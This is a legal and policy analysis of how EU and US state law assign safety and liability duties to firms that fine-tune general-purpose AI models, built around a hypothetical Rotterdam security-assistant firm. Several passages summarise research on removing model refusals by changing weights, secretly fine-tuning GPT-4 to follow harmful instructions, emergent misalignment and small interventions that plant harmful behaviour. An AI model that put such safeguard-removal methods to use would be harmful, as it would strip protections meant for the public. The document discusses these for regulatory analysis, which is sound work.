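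In LexisNexis' *How the EU's rules on AI models will ripple*, which predates the guidelines, Barry Scannell of the law firm William Fry offers a narrower possible reading of the Act, in which fine-tuning shifts duties significantly only if it gives an application a purpose that the Act regulates strictly. Under that reading, creating the hate chatbot would still not shift duties significantly. Zhang (2026), in *Liability for Third-Party Fine-Tuning*, is closer to Hacker and Holweg, wanting liability rules to recognise fine-tuning as a stage between development and deployment. Zhang finds that the AI Act has begun to move that way through its doctrine of substantial modification, but applying that doctrine to general-purpose models still depends on the analogy.

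Under Article 25, a company that puts its own name on someone else's high-risk system becomes the provider, and Hacker and Holweg would apply this rule to general-purpose models too. In their example, a firm that gives its employees an assistant based on GPT-4 and calls it "PromptCompany-GPT" becomes a provider without changing the model, although it could avoid this by choosing a fantasy name such as "UnicornGPT". The Rotterdam firm sells its assistant under its own name, so on this argument it might be a provider regardless of how fine-tuning changed the model.

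### Three ways to treat a small fine-tune

Hacker and Holweg call a modification substantial if it substantially increases at least one relevant risk, such as discrimination, false statements or help with biological weapons. But they call it insubstantial if it reduces several risks and increases only one, provided that the reduced risks matter most for the model's purpose. These two statements conflict when the increased risk is grave. For example, fine-tuning might make a medical model more accurate and less biased, but also much more useful to someone trying to make a pathogen. The exception makes sense only when the increase in risk is small.

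They then compare three ways to apply this standard when a fine-tune's effects are still unknown. One is to presume that every fine-tune is substantial until thorough tests show that the model's risks are materially unchanged. The modifier would have to run the tests before release and document them well enough for a regulator to check. This fits the Act's risk-based logic and allows for unpredictable effects, but many small companies lack the skills and money to comply.

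A regulator could instead presume that small modifications are harmless, which is how Hacker and Holweg understand the Commission's approach. Companies can then apply the rule with a simple calculation of compute. But small modifications sometimes have large effects. Hacker and Holweg point to emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task makes a model behave badly in unrelated ones, and to attacks that plant harmful behaviour in a model with a small intervention. Compute also doesn't measure changes to a model's behaviour that involve no training, such as those a company makes by rewriting the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation.

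Hacker and Holweg prefer to combine the compute threshold with a fairly simple risk analysis, which they call compute and consequence scanning. They accept that a threshold of one third may seem too high, but argue that the risk analysis would catch the dangerous cases below it.

### The combined test

The first step applies only if the modifier's change involved training. The modifier compares the compute it used with one third of the original model's training compute. If it used more, it is a provider unless it produces extensive evidence that the modification was not substantial.

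The modifier scans for consequences in every case. Consequence scanning comes from failure mode and effects analysis, in which engineers list the ways a product could fail and rank them by severity, likelihood and ease of detection. The scan covers everyone the product might affect. For the Rotterdam assistant, the list might include banks that rely on bad security advice and strangers whose computers a criminal attacks using the assistant. If a technically informed scan shows that the modification creates major risks, the modifier is a provider, even if the modification used very little compute.

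A modifier that significantly increases any risk relevant under the Act has the ordinary documentation and copyright duties. It needs the Article 55 safety programme only if the increased risk is systemic. The Commission's final test does not distinguish between kinds of risk for modifiers of systemic-risk models.

Hacker and Holweg start from a presumption against the modifier for some kinds of change. Reinforcement learning can alter how a model weighs competing values, so they would treat whoever does it as a provider unless there is evidence that the risks have stayed the same. They take a similar view of changing a model's weights to stop it refusing harmful requests. The table compares their results with the Commission's.

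| Modification | Provider under the one-third test? | Provider under the combined test? |
|---|---|---|
| Connecting a model to an ordinary company archive | No | Normally no |
| Connecting it to a nuclear oversight agency's files | No | Yes, if the scan finds a major risk |
| Short fine-tune on well-curated industrial data | No | Normally no |
| Short fine-tune on hate speech or heavily biased data | No | Yes |
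| Reinforcement learning from human ratings | Depends on compute | Yes, unless evidence shows stable risks |
| Changing weights to remove refusals | Normally no | Normally yes |

### One case caught, one not

In one of Hacker and Holweg's examples, a fine-tuned model falsely accuses a law professor of a crime. The fine-tuning data included several news reports of similar accusations at the same institution, and the model learned a false connection. The training may have used far less than a third of the original compute. But a scan of the data would have found news reports about real people and shown that a model trained on them might make false claims about such people. The company that fine-tuned the model is therefore a provider, at least for the ordinary duties. Hacker and Holweg leave open whether false statements of this kind can amount to a systemic risk.

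In another example, an industrial company connects a model to its maintenance documents so that workers can ask how to service a machine. It uses retrieval-augmented generation, in which software finds the relevant passages and adds them to each question without changing the model's weights. The documents are out of date, and a worker who follows the model's answer gets hurt.

A scan would reveal this danger too, since mistakes with heavy machinery can kill. Yet Hacker and Holweg do not treat the company as a provider. The tests under Article 55 would often miss the error, because they would compare the model's answers with the documents and find that they match. The company already has a reason to choose the right documents, since it would have to compensate the worker under ordinary tort law. Hacker and Holweg would make an exception only for potentially catastrophic uses, such as in nuclear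 power plants or the response to a biochemical attack.

So a serious risk is not always enough under the combined test. At least for retrieval systems, it also matters whether a model provider's duties would address the risk. This makes the first example less convincing too, because keeping records and having a copyright policy would do little to stop a model from inventing accusations, and the professor could already sue for defamation.

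Hacker and Holweg do not discuss a security assistant, but their test might well apply to the Rotterdam firm. The firm trained the model on software flaws, and large-scale cyberattacks are a plausible systemic risk. The firm could reply that the base model already contained information about most of those flaws. The test concerns the increase in risk, so the answer would depend on comparing the two models. Even if a derivative kept every dangerous ability of its base model, no burden would shift to the modifier as long as the modification did not add to the danger.

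### Cost, uncertainty and self-assessment

A good scan takes much more work than the one-third calculation, because it needs people who understand both the model and those it might harm. Hacker and Holweg accept that their full approach could be prohibitive for small firms, so they offer a simplified one, in which a small firm that mainly customises existing models would do a consequence scan, follow an established code of conduct and fill in standard documentation templates. It would generally face the same liability in court as a large company.

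This makes it cheaper to find out whether a firm is a provider, but it may not reduce the cost of compliance, because a firm still faces Article 55 if the scan finds a systemic risk. Hacker and Holweg therefore also want the Commission to create intermediate duties, preferably through a delegated act, a binding supplement to the law that would need a new mandate. Firms that make substantial modifications would evaluate the risk in proportion to the change, and others would only have to document their own analysis. Without such a reform, a firm would still go straight from no duties to full ones, and the scan would put more small firms in that position.

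They would also share the cost of testing. The original developer would test the base model, and the modifier would repeat those tests on its own version and examine the differences. But every modifier would still have to do some work. Elsewhere in the article, Hacker and Holweg argue that developers of coding models should have duties because it is cheaper for one company to act at the source than for a thousand to act downstream. A critic could use the same argument against asking a thousand modifiers to scan their models.

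The outcome of a scan is also hard to predict. In a common form of failure mode analysis, engineers score severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection from 1 to 10 and multiply the three numbers. Suppose one analyst scores the risk of criminals misusing the Rotterdam assistant at 9, 3 and 8, which gives 216, and another scores it at 9, 2 and 5, which gives 90. Hacker and Holweg set no score above which a risk is major, so the firm cannot tell from either number whether it is a provider. They suggest that companies may want to be cautious and assume that significant fine-tuning makes them providers. This advice is sensible but gives a firm much less certainty than the Commission's calculation.

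The scan could also miss some of the cases that Hacker and Holweg use to justify it. In emergent misalignment, the training data give little sign of how the model will behave elsewhere, so an analyst who studied only the data might see nothing wrong. Finding the problem would require testing the finished model. Hacker and Holweg write of scans that show emergent misalignment, so they seem to expect some testing. But the more testing a scan includes, the closer it comes to the first approach, with the same costs for small firms.

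Finally, the modifier does the scan itself and benefits from finding no major risk. Hacker and Holweg say that firms will and should act to minimise their chance of becoming providers. They recommend audit trails and a voluntary registry of modified models, but a careless firm is unlikely to register. Liability is a stronger safeguard because a firm that dismisses a risk may still have to pay if someone gets hurt, though how strong it is depends on how easily the injured person can win in court.

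### When a modifier counts as a manufacturer

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces product liability rules from 1985. Manufacturers are liable for defective products even if they were not negligent. The directive expressly includes software, and DataGuidance's *EU* (2024) notes that Recital 13 treats developers of AI systems as manufacturers.

Under Article 8(2), anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then supplies it commercially or puts it into service, counts as its manufacturer. If product safety law sets a threshold for a "substantial" modification, that threshold applies. Otherwise, the modification must change the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer did not foresee in its initial risk assessment. It must also create a new hazard, change the nature of the hazard or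 increase the level of risk.

Neither condition depends on compute, so training on one billion tokens could be enough if it made the Rotterdam assistant dangerous in a new way. But under the first condition, the firm's modification might not be substantial if the original developer's risk assessment covered fine-tuning on security reports. Oddly, this makes it harder to treat modifiers as manufacturers when the original developer has been more thorough.

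A modification is within the original manufacturer's control if the manufacturer carries it out, authorises it or consents to it. A developer that fine-tunes a model for a customer on its own machines would therefore probably remain the manufacturer. The Commission's position on such services under the AI Act is less clear. It is also less clear whether a licence that allows everyone to modify a model counts as consent.

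The Rotterdam firm may be a manufacturer even without Article 8(2). The European Union's definition also covers anyone who develops a product or presents themselves as its manufacturer by putting their name on it. A court might see the assistant as a new product and the downloaded model as a component. The firm would then also be liable for defects in the model.

Under the directive, individuals can claim only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property that they don't use exclusively for work, and loss of data that they don't use professionally. A customer who lost family photographs because of the assistant might be able to claim, but a bank that lost money because of it could not.

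The law professor would usually have to rely on national law, because false accusations alone are not damage under the directive. Hacker and Holweg note that claimants under national law usually have to prove fault, and that the Commission has withdrawn a proposed AI Liability Directive that might have helped them. National courts can still hold companies responsible for text their software produces. In 2013 Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that Google could be liable for defamatory search suggestions if it failed to act once it knew of them. Hacker and Holweg expect courts to apply similar standards to companies that modify language models.

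### When courts presume a defect

The claimant normally has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. Under Article 10 of the European Union's directive, however, a court presumes that the product was defective in any of these situations:

- the defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence when the rules require it
- the claimant shows that the product breaches a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm suffered
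- the claimant shows that an obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use or under ordinary circumstances

Once the defect is established, the court presumes that it caused the damage if the damage is typical of such a defect. Under a broader rule for complex cases, the court must presume a defect or causal link if the claimant shows that it is likely but faces excessive difficulties in proving it, even after disclosure. This could often help people harmed by language models, because even developers struggle to explain why a model gave a particular answer. The defendant can rebut all these presumptions.

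A presumption of defect differs from a presumption of dangerous capability. The AI Act's presumption concerns a model's general capabilities and leads to preventive duties before anyone gets hurt. The directive's presumptions apply in a lawsuit about harm that has already happened and concern whether the product was as safe as people were entitled to expect. A small translation model that gets the dose on a medicine label wrong may be defective without having high-impact capabilities, while one of the world's most capable models may have no defect that could have caused the claimant's injury.

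The AI Act can still affect a liability case. If a modifier is a provider and fails to do a required risk assessment, a claimant could argue that the modifier breached a mandatory safety requirement and that the court should presume a defect. But the claimant would have to show that the requirement was meant to prevent the kind of harm the claimant suffered. That would be hard if the modifier had only failed to keep proper records.

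### The defence for unmodified parts

A modifier that counts as a manufacturer under Article 8(2) is not liable if it proves that the defect relates to a part of the product that the modification did not affect. This is fairly easy to apply to a machine. For example, a company that rebuilds a car's engine can show that the steering was already faulty. But fine-tuning can change every weight in a model slightly, so there may be no unaffected part.

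Hacker and Holweg propose allocating liability by comparing the behavior of the base and modified models. Suppose testers ask each model the same 1,000 questions. If the base model gives the harmful answer twice and the modified one gives it 60 times, the modification probably caused the problem. If the numbers are 58 and 60, the base model probably had the problem already. If they are 20 and 60, both companies may have contributed, and the claimant may be able to recover the full amount from either.

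This requires a copy of the original base model. A firm that downloaded the weights can keep one, but a customer who fine-tuned a model through an online service can't, and the developer may have withdrawn that version. Hacker and Holweg propose a voluntary repository where developers would deposit reference copies. If a developer had not deposited one, courts could presume the developer liable until it showed that the base model did not produce the harmful output. Hacker and Holweg accept that this would need new legislation.

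### The start date and national laws

The new rules apply to products placed on the market or put into service from 9 December 2026. The directive originally said "after 9 December", but a May 2026 correction changed this to "after 8 December", as Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) explains. The 1985 rules still apply to older products, and Legal 500's *Cross-border Class Actions, Collective Redress, And The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) predicts that the two regimes will run side by side for about ten years. According to Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a substantial modification after the start date may bring an older product under the new rules. A company that substantially modifies a 2025 model in 2027 could therefore fall under the new rules.

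A directive imposes duties on private companies only through national law, and member states have until 9 December 2026 to pass it. At least four had done so by late November. Less than four months before the deadline, Reed Smith counted Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania as finished and twelve other countries with drafts, and knew of no public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain. Germany was one of the twelve, but A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026) reports that it published its new law on 27 October. Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026), dated 3 November, lists only Hungary and Croatia as finished, but Reed Smith gives the date and number of the Lithuanian law. The Dutch bill, which matters most to the Rotterdam firm, was in parliament when Reed Smith wrote and was on course for adoption in the autumn.

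National laws may differ in ways that matter to modifiers. Reed Smith notes that Finland and Sweden have proposed a less demanding test than "excessive difficulties", which would help claimants rely on a presumption. The directive doesn't expressly allow this, so courts may have to decide whether it is lawful. A&O Shearman reports that German courts can order companies outside the lawsuit to disclose evidence at the claimant's request. Someone suing a modifier could therefore seek evidence from the base model's developer. The developer could refuse to reveal its trade secrets, and the court would not presume a defect because the developer disclosed nothing.

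### Matching new providers with new manufacturers

Hacker and Holweg want the AI Act and the directive to apply to modifiers in the same cases. A company that became a new provider by substantially modifying a model would automatically be a new manufacturer too, provided it met the other conditions of Article 8(2). They start from the directive's reference to product safety law. The EU's General Product Safety Regulation defines substantial modification for consumer products, but it is uncertain whether that regulation covers software sold separately. Hacker and Holweg argue that the AI Act's definition should apply because the Act is the more specific safety law for AI. The law would then use one concept of substantial modification, whether or not the AI was part of a consumer product.

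How well this works depends on who counts as a provider. If courts treated "manufacturer" and "provider" as equivalent and used the Commission's one-third test, the Rotterdam firm would not be a new manufacturer under Article 8(2), however dangerous its two weeks of training had made the model. Hacker and Holweg also write that a modifier might be a manufacturer without being a provider, which is inconsistent with treating the terms as equivalent.

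The AI Act's definition of substantial modification also fits general-purpose models poorly, because it refers to a conformity assessment that those models do not undergo. A court could decide that the Act sets no threshold for modified models and apply the directive's own two conditions instead. One of those conditions is a new or increased hazard, so much of Hacker and Holweg's view could enter liability law even if the Commission kept its compute test for the AI Act.

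## The view that the original developer should answer for derivatives

The Rotterdam firm has little experience testing for large-scale risks. The company that trained its base model has complete records and far more money, and Article 55 already requires it to test the model. Under the third view, the burden would therefore stay with that company, even for derivatives that others make.

Suppose a full safety evaluation costs €2 million and 1,000 companies fine-tune the same model. If each company evaluates its own version, they spend €2 billion in total. If the original developer evaluates the base model and 20 fine-tuned versions that resemble what its customers will probably make, it spends €42 million. The cheaper approach is only worthwhile if testing those 20 versions shows enough about the 1,000 that the companies make.

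In *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025) of the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford compare the ways a government could divide this work. They think regulating original developers is a sensible place to start, because these companies generally have the resources to reduce risks. Modifiers are numerous and varied. Hugging Face, a website where people share models, reportedly hosted more than 900,000 of them, many apparently modified versions of others. The number of organisations on Microsoft's service for using and adapting OpenAI's models grew from about 1,000 in early 2023 to more than 18,000 by the end of that year.

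### How modifiers add risk

A modifier can remove or weaken the original developer's safety features. Williams and colleagues cite research showing that people can undo a model's safety training fairly cheaply while preserving most of its abilities. In one study, researchers secretly fine-tuned GPT-4 through OpenAI's online service to follow harmful instructions. In another, fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless datasets unintentionally made models less safe.

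A modifier can also make the model more capable. Williams and colleagues rely on Davidson and others, who measured each improvement by the extra training compute needed for the same gain. Most of the techniques they studied were worth more than a fivefold increase in training compute, and many were worth more than a twentyfold increase. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. An original developer that tests only the model it releases could therefore badly underestimate what the model will be able to do a year later.

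A modifier may not notice that it has damaged a safeguard, and if it can only access the model through an online service, it may be unable to repair the damage. The original developer understands the base model better but can't predict every change. The case for holding the developer responsible is therefore weaker than the cost comparison suggests, because the developer would be paying to test products that don't exist yet.

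There is also little evidence that modifications have caused actual harm. Williams and colleagues found surprisingly few verifiable cases. In their best example, people modified image generators such as Stable Diffusion to make more realistic deepfakes, but the researchers do not know whether the deepfakes reported in the press came from modified models.

### Regulating upstream, downstream or neither

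A government could regulate modifiers directly, for instance by making them test for new dangerous abilities or report incidents. The regulator could then act, without going through the original developer, against a company that had made a model dangerous. But the rules would reach many more companies, and small ones would find compliance hardest. Some might leave the market, and others might ignore the rules, expecting no one to check.

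If the government regulated original developers instead, it could require them to screen the customers who modify their models, monitor what those customers do, and state in their licences which changes are likely to increase risk. A developer could also leave a safety margin when it assesses a model, so that a modest improvement by someone else would not make the model dangerous. Many developers claim to take some of these steps already.

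Williams and colleagues see serious disadvantages in relying on this approach alone. A regulator might have no power over a modifier that deliberately made a model dangerous. A developer barred by law from training on certain data could set up a subsidiary to do the fine-tuning. Cautious developers might ban modification altogether or store their customers' conversations for long periods to prove they were monitoring them. Many of the measures would also be impractical for open models.

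A government could also pass no new rules and rely on voluntary guidance and tort law. This would avoid regulating speculative risks. But courts act only after someone has been hurt, and a claimant would struggle to prove which company had been careless. The paper mentions that legislators could help claimants with a presumption of responsibility, but it does not develop the idea.

They recommend that governments publish voluntary guidance for both original developers and modifiers. Under their proposal, any law that makes original developers reduce their models' risks should also make them consider how others might modify those models. These developers would have to work out which changes are likely to raise risk to an unacceptable level, and add safeguards where they can. Governments should meanwhile watch for harm from modified models and regulate modifiers if the other measures prove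 insufficient.

### When modifiers would have duties of their own

Williams and colleagues sketch how that later regulation could work. It would apply only if the law already covered the base model. A modifier would have duties if it had significantly altered the model's safeguards, and had done so intentionally or knowingly. It would also have them if it had other reasons to believe that its changes could have created an unacceptable risk. A regulator might look at whether:

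- the original developer had warned against the change
- the modified model was much better at tasks used in high-risk fields
- the modification had used a lot of compute

The modifier would have to register with the authorities and explain what it had changed and why. It would then have to show either that the modification had not raised risk to an unacceptable level or that the modifier had dealt with the added risk. This is close to a burden of rebuttal, but it would be based on what the modifier did and knew, with compute as only one sign among several.

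The Rotterdam firm might escape these duties if it left the refusals unchanged and its assistant was only slightly better than the base model at finding security flaws. If its own tests showed a large improvement, it would have reason to believe that the risk had risen. A firm that ran no tests might be more likely to escape the duties, since it would have less reason to believe this. Williams and colleagues accept that their scheme relies on modifiers' own judgement, which they consider necessary because the possible changes vary so much.

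One proposal would keep the original developer responsible for foreseeable modifications even after a modifier had acquired duties. This avoids a weakness of the one-third test, under which responsibility can pass from the developer to the modifier at a single threshold. But both companies may then pay to examine the same risk.

### California's early safety determination

California came close to making original developers answer for derivatives in 2024. Its legislature passed Senate Bill 1047 in August, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September. The bill applied to "covered models", which for most of the bill's history meant models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It aimed to prevent critical harms such as mass casualties or cyberattacks causing at least $500 million of damage.

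The 8 April 2024 draft of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) let developers avoid many of its duties by making a "positive safety determination". A developer could make one if it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that its model had a hazardous capability or might come close to having one. The developer had to leave a margin for safety and allow for later modifications. A capability counted even if it appeared only after outside experts fine-tuned the model to demonstrate it.

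This was in effect a rebuttable presumption. A large amount of compute brought a model under the law, but the developer could avoid some of the duties by showing that the model did not warrant them and certifying its reasons under penalty of perjury. The evidence had to cover what others might do with the model as well as the version the developer planned to release, so a model that a week of fine-tuning could make harmful would not have qualified for reduced duties.

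The draft treated any modified copy as a derivative, however much the modifier had changed it, and placed the duties on the original developer, so modifiers did not have to make a safety determination. Before releasing a model that lacked a safety determination, that developer had to take reasonable steps to stop people from using the model or its derivatives to cause critical harm. It also had to set reasonable requirements for anyone who built a derivative.

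Later that spring the California Legislature renamed the determination a "limited duty exemption", and in the 5 June draft it replaced reasonable exclusion with "reasonable assurance". The evidence still had to account for later modifications. The final bill contained no such exemption, so a developer above the threshold would have had to comply even if it could prove that its model was harmless.

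### From 25% to a fixed amount

Under the April draft, the original developer would have been responsible for a modified model even if another company had used more compute to modify it than the developer had used to train the original. The June draft no longer counted a fine-tuned model as a derivative if the modifier had used more than 25% of the original compute. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz explained in *SB 1047 Is Weakened* that above this limit the modifier becomes responsible for the model, while below it the original developer has done most of the work.

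The June draft did not specify whether the original compute counted in deciding if a modifier's product was a covered model. Suppose a modifier spent 3.5 × 10^25 operations on a base model trained with 1.2 × 10^26. That is about 29% of the original compute, enough that the product would no longer be a derivative. If only the modifier's own compute counted, the product would also fall below the 10^26 threshold for a covered model, and neither company would have the bill's main duties for it.

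The bill that the California Legislature passed, which was later vetoed, closed this gap. A fine-tuned version of a covered model would have become a new covered model if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. Whoever did the fine-tuning would have counted as its developer and had the same duties as a company that had trained a covered model from scratch. *Regulating the Future* (2024), a summary of the bill by the law firm Gibson Dunn, gives the same two figures.

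The table compares the amounts of fine-tuning compute at which responsibility would have passed to the modifier, with the Commission's one-third test alongside.

| Original compute | June 2024 draft (25%) | Bill as passed (if cost also exceeds $10 million) | Commission (one third) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 × 10^26 | 3 × 10^25 | 3 × 10^25 | 4 × 10^25 |
| 4 × 10^26 | 1 × 10^26 | 3 × 10^25 | 1.3 × 10^26 |
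| 1 × 10^27 | 2.5 × 10^26 | 3 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^26 |

A modifier could apply California's fixed threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations without knowing how much compute the original developer had used. But as base models grew, that amount would have represented an ever smaller change. The bill therefore let a state agency set a new compute threshold from 2027, while the $10 million figure stayed in the statute, adjusted only for inflation.

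Suppose an hour on one AI chip costs $2.50 and yields 1.5 × 10^18 useful operations. A modifier would then need 20 million chip-hours to reach 3 × 10^25 operations, which would cost $50 million. At these prices only the compute threshold matters, and the dollar threshold would start to protect modifiers only if computing became about five times cheaper.

### What counted as a derivative

The final bill defined a "covered model derivative" as any of these:

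- an unmodified copy of a covered model
- a copy modified in some way other than fine-tuning, for example by giving it access to tools
- a copy fine-tuned with no more than 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million
- a copy combined with other software

Read literally, the third item leaves out fine-tunes that cost $10 million or less, which is nearly all of them. A $50,000 fine-tune was too small to be a new covered model, but it did not clearly count as a derivative either unless someone had combined it with other software. This looks like a drafting mistake, since it would make little sense for the original developer to answer for unmodified copies and expensive fine-tunes but not for cheap ones.

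The mistake would probably have mattered less than it seems. The California Legislature separately defined "post-training modification" to include fine-tuning of any size and the removal of safeguards, and it required the developer's safety protocol to explain how its tests assessed the risks of such modifications. A developer also had to consider whether its own model could "materially enable" a critical harm. If a terrorist used a cheaply fine-tuned version to build a weapon, the state could argue that the original model had enabled it.

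Small modifiers were in a clearer position. Mowshowitz writes in *Guide to SB 1047* that, apart from some whistleblower protections and rules for those who rent out very large computing clusters, the law would apply only to people who trained a model costing $100 million or more or spent $10 million or more fine-tuning one. A firm like the one in Rotterdam would therefore have had nothing to prove. Its actual base model, at 3.6 × 10^25 operations, was well below the 10^26 threshold, so the bill would not have covered the original developer either.

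### What the original developer owed

The original developer's central duty was to take reasonable care, the standard that courts already apply in negligence cases. It did not have to guarantee that every derivative would be harmless. The *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* explains that the sponsors replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care" because models can behave unexpectedly and nobody can foresee every harm.

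Before training began, the developer had to write a protocol for testing whether the model or its derivatives posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It also had to address the possibility that someone would use the model to create another covered model. So the original developer had to consider heavy fine-tunes in advance, even when responsibility for them passed to a new developer.

AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), an unofficial copy of the final text, lists further duties before release. The developer had to assess whether its model could cause or materially enable a critical harm, and record its tests in enough detail for others to repeat them. It had to take reasonable care to install safeguards against critical harm by the model and its derivatives, and to make harmful actions traceable to the model responsible. The developer could not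 release the model if there remained an unreasonable risk that it or a derivative would cause such harm.

That last rule is the strongest legal form of upstream responsibility, because it makes the release decision depend on what strangers will do with the model afterwards. A developer that knew anyone could remove its model's refusals for a few hundred dollars would have had to judge the model as if it had none. It could still have released a model that wasn't dangerous without refusals.

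### The open-source objection

Holding the original developer responsible for derivatives helps open-source developers who adapt other people's models and burdens those who release the originals. The essay *Q and A on Proposed SB 1047* responds to the claim that the bill would "outlaw open models" by pointing out that most open models are derivatives, on which the bill placed no requirements. If someone adapted Meta's largest Llama 3 model, Meta was responsible for the safety of the result.

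Under this view, the burden falls on companies like Meta, which publish weights that anyone can copy and have no way to supervise or recall the copies. MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal* reports that supporters of open models objected especially to the "full shutdown" duty, which required developers to be able to stop their models from running. They feared that only developers of closed models could comply.

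The sponsors responded in June by excluding models distributed under a standard licence that the developer grants to everyone without negotiation. The final bill limited the shutdown requirement to training and to models and derivatives that the developer controlled. Even the April draft had covered only copies within a person's custody, control or possession, so the fear was partly a misreading. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) lists the "kill switch" among the provisions that opponents had misrepresented.

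The amendments resolved the objection about shutdown but not the more basic one about control. The developer's duty to take reasonable care also covered derivatives it did not control. A closed developer could meet this duty by monitoring its customers and cutting off the dangerous ones. An open developer could do little after release, so it had fewer ways to show that it had been careful. The bill reduced this burden by excluding harms based on information that people could reasonably get elsewhere, and harms that the developer's own conduct had not caused or materially enabled.

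### How California and New York now count fine-tuning

A year later, on 29 September 2025, California's governor signed a lighter law, *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which mainly requires large developers to publish and follow their own safety frameworks. It defines a frontier model as a broadly usable model trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" that the developer applies to an earlier model.

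New York's version is almost identical. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* adopted the same definitions in amendments that the governor signed on 27 March 2026. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) notes that the amendments also removed an earlier rule on distilled models.

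Suppose a firm spends 2.4 × 10^21 operations fine-tuning a model that another company trained with 3 × 10^26. The result is a frontier model because its cumulative compute exceeds 10^26 operations. It is less obvious whether the firm is a "frontier developer".

On a broad reading of the law, a firm that trains a frontier model a little further is itself a frontier developer. The law defines a frontier developer as someone who has trained a frontier model using enough compute to meet its technical specifications. Those specifications add the compute from the original run to that from later fine-tuning, and they don't require one company to have done both. The firm therefore qualifies if the combined total is high enough.

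The narrower reading relies on the condition that "the person has used, or intends to use" that much computing power. The firm used about 1/40,000 of 10^26 operations, and the other company used the rest. The counting rule still has a purpose on this reading, because it stops a developer from counting only the latest run when it builds a new model on its own earlier one.

The narrow reading is stronger. If every modifier inherited the original compute, the words about what the person has used would add almost nothing, and a student who fine-tuned a frontier model over a weekend would be a frontier developer. California's legislators also wrote that they wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes the threshold as cumulative, and Cooley warns that later training could push a model over it, but neither statement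 settles who the model's developer is. Neither state appears to have published guidance on fine-tuners.

The narrow reading leaves a gap when two companies cross the 10^26 threshold together. If one trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and another adds 2 × 10^25, the total of 1.1 × 10^26 makes the result a frontier model. But that model has no frontier developer, because neither company used 10^26 operations itself. The Commission's final guidelines contain a similar gap around 10^25.

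The broad reading would close the gap but burden small modifiers. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, a lobbying submission in the German parliament's register, raised this objection to the Commission's draft rule on combined compute. It argued that a very small modification could take a model from just below the threshold to above it, and a small company would then have the heaviest duties although it had barely changed the risk. The objection is fair, but it is at least as good a reason to move the burden back to the original developer as it is to have no rule.

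Illinois has also enacted a law on frontier models, SB 315, which raises the same question. The answer depends on whether the law defines a developer by the compute one company has used or by all the compute that went into the model.

### Revenue and rebuttal

The revenue test would exempt most modifiers from the main duties even on the broad reading. In California and New York, those duties fall on large frontier developers, which must have had more than $500 million in annual revenue, counting affiliates. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that New York adopted this figure in place of a compute-based test. A smaller frontier developer does not have to publish a safety framework or summaries of catastrophic risk assessments.

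It would still have to publish a short report when it released a new or substantially modified frontier model, covering matters such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions. It couldn't make materially false statements about catastrophic risk, and it would have to report critical safety incidents within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. But New York's attorney general can seek civil penalties, up to $1 million for a first violation, only from large frontier developers.

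The broad reading would therefore burden large companies outside the AI industry most. A supermarket chain with $20 billion in revenue that fine-tuned a frontier model on its delivery records would have to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, while a specialist start-up that made a model much better at hacking would not. The legislators probably did not intend this, which is another reason to prefer the narrow reading.

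Neither California nor New York lets a developer rebut its classification. A model trained with more than 10^26 operations is a frontier model by definition, even if tests show that it is less capable than much smaller ones. The developer can use those tests to decide, under its own framework, how many precautions the model needs. So a modifier in either state has no presumption to inherit, and its status depends on whether it meets the definition of a frontier developer.

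The original developer keeps some responsibility for derivatives under both laws, though less clearly than under SB 1047. The California Legislature defined "catastrophic risk" to include foreseeable risks that a developer's deployment of its model would materially contribute to, and defined "deploy" to include making the model available for others to modify. It therefore seems that a large developer that releases a frontier model's weights must consider foreseeable modifications when it assesses catastrophic risk. This is an inference from the two definitions, and the list of topics a safety framework must cover does not mention modifications by others.

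New York's law also leaves large frontier developers free to argue that another person was responsible for a harm. An original developer could therefore blame a modifier, who might have had no duties under the act.

### The converse of the Commission's reasoning

The Commission justified its one-third test partly by arguing that an original developer cannot reasonably foresee how a very large modification will change systemic risk. If only larger changes are unforeseeable, smaller ones seem to fall within the original developer's risk assessment under Article 55. The developer of the Rotterdam firm's base model would then have to consider what happens when someone fine-tunes it on reports about software flaws.

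The Commission does not state as a rule that the original developer must account for modifications below the one-third compute threshold, and this does not strictly follow from what it wrote. Some modifications above the threshold may be unforeseeable, but that does not mean every smaller one is foreseeable. A developer can no more predict the effect of secret data in a modification that uses 30% of the original training compute than in one that uses 35%. Still, the inference fits the duty to assess a model's risks throughout its life, and without it nobody would have to consider the effects of modifications below the threshold.

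The original developer probably has no duty to test the Rotterdam assistant, since other companies' modifications are not part of its model's lifecycle. On the most plausible version of the inference, the developer must assess the base model with the kinds of changes others will foreseeably make in mind. If a trial fine-tune on security reports made a copy of the base model much better at attacking networks, the developer might have to strengthen its safeguards or change its release plans.

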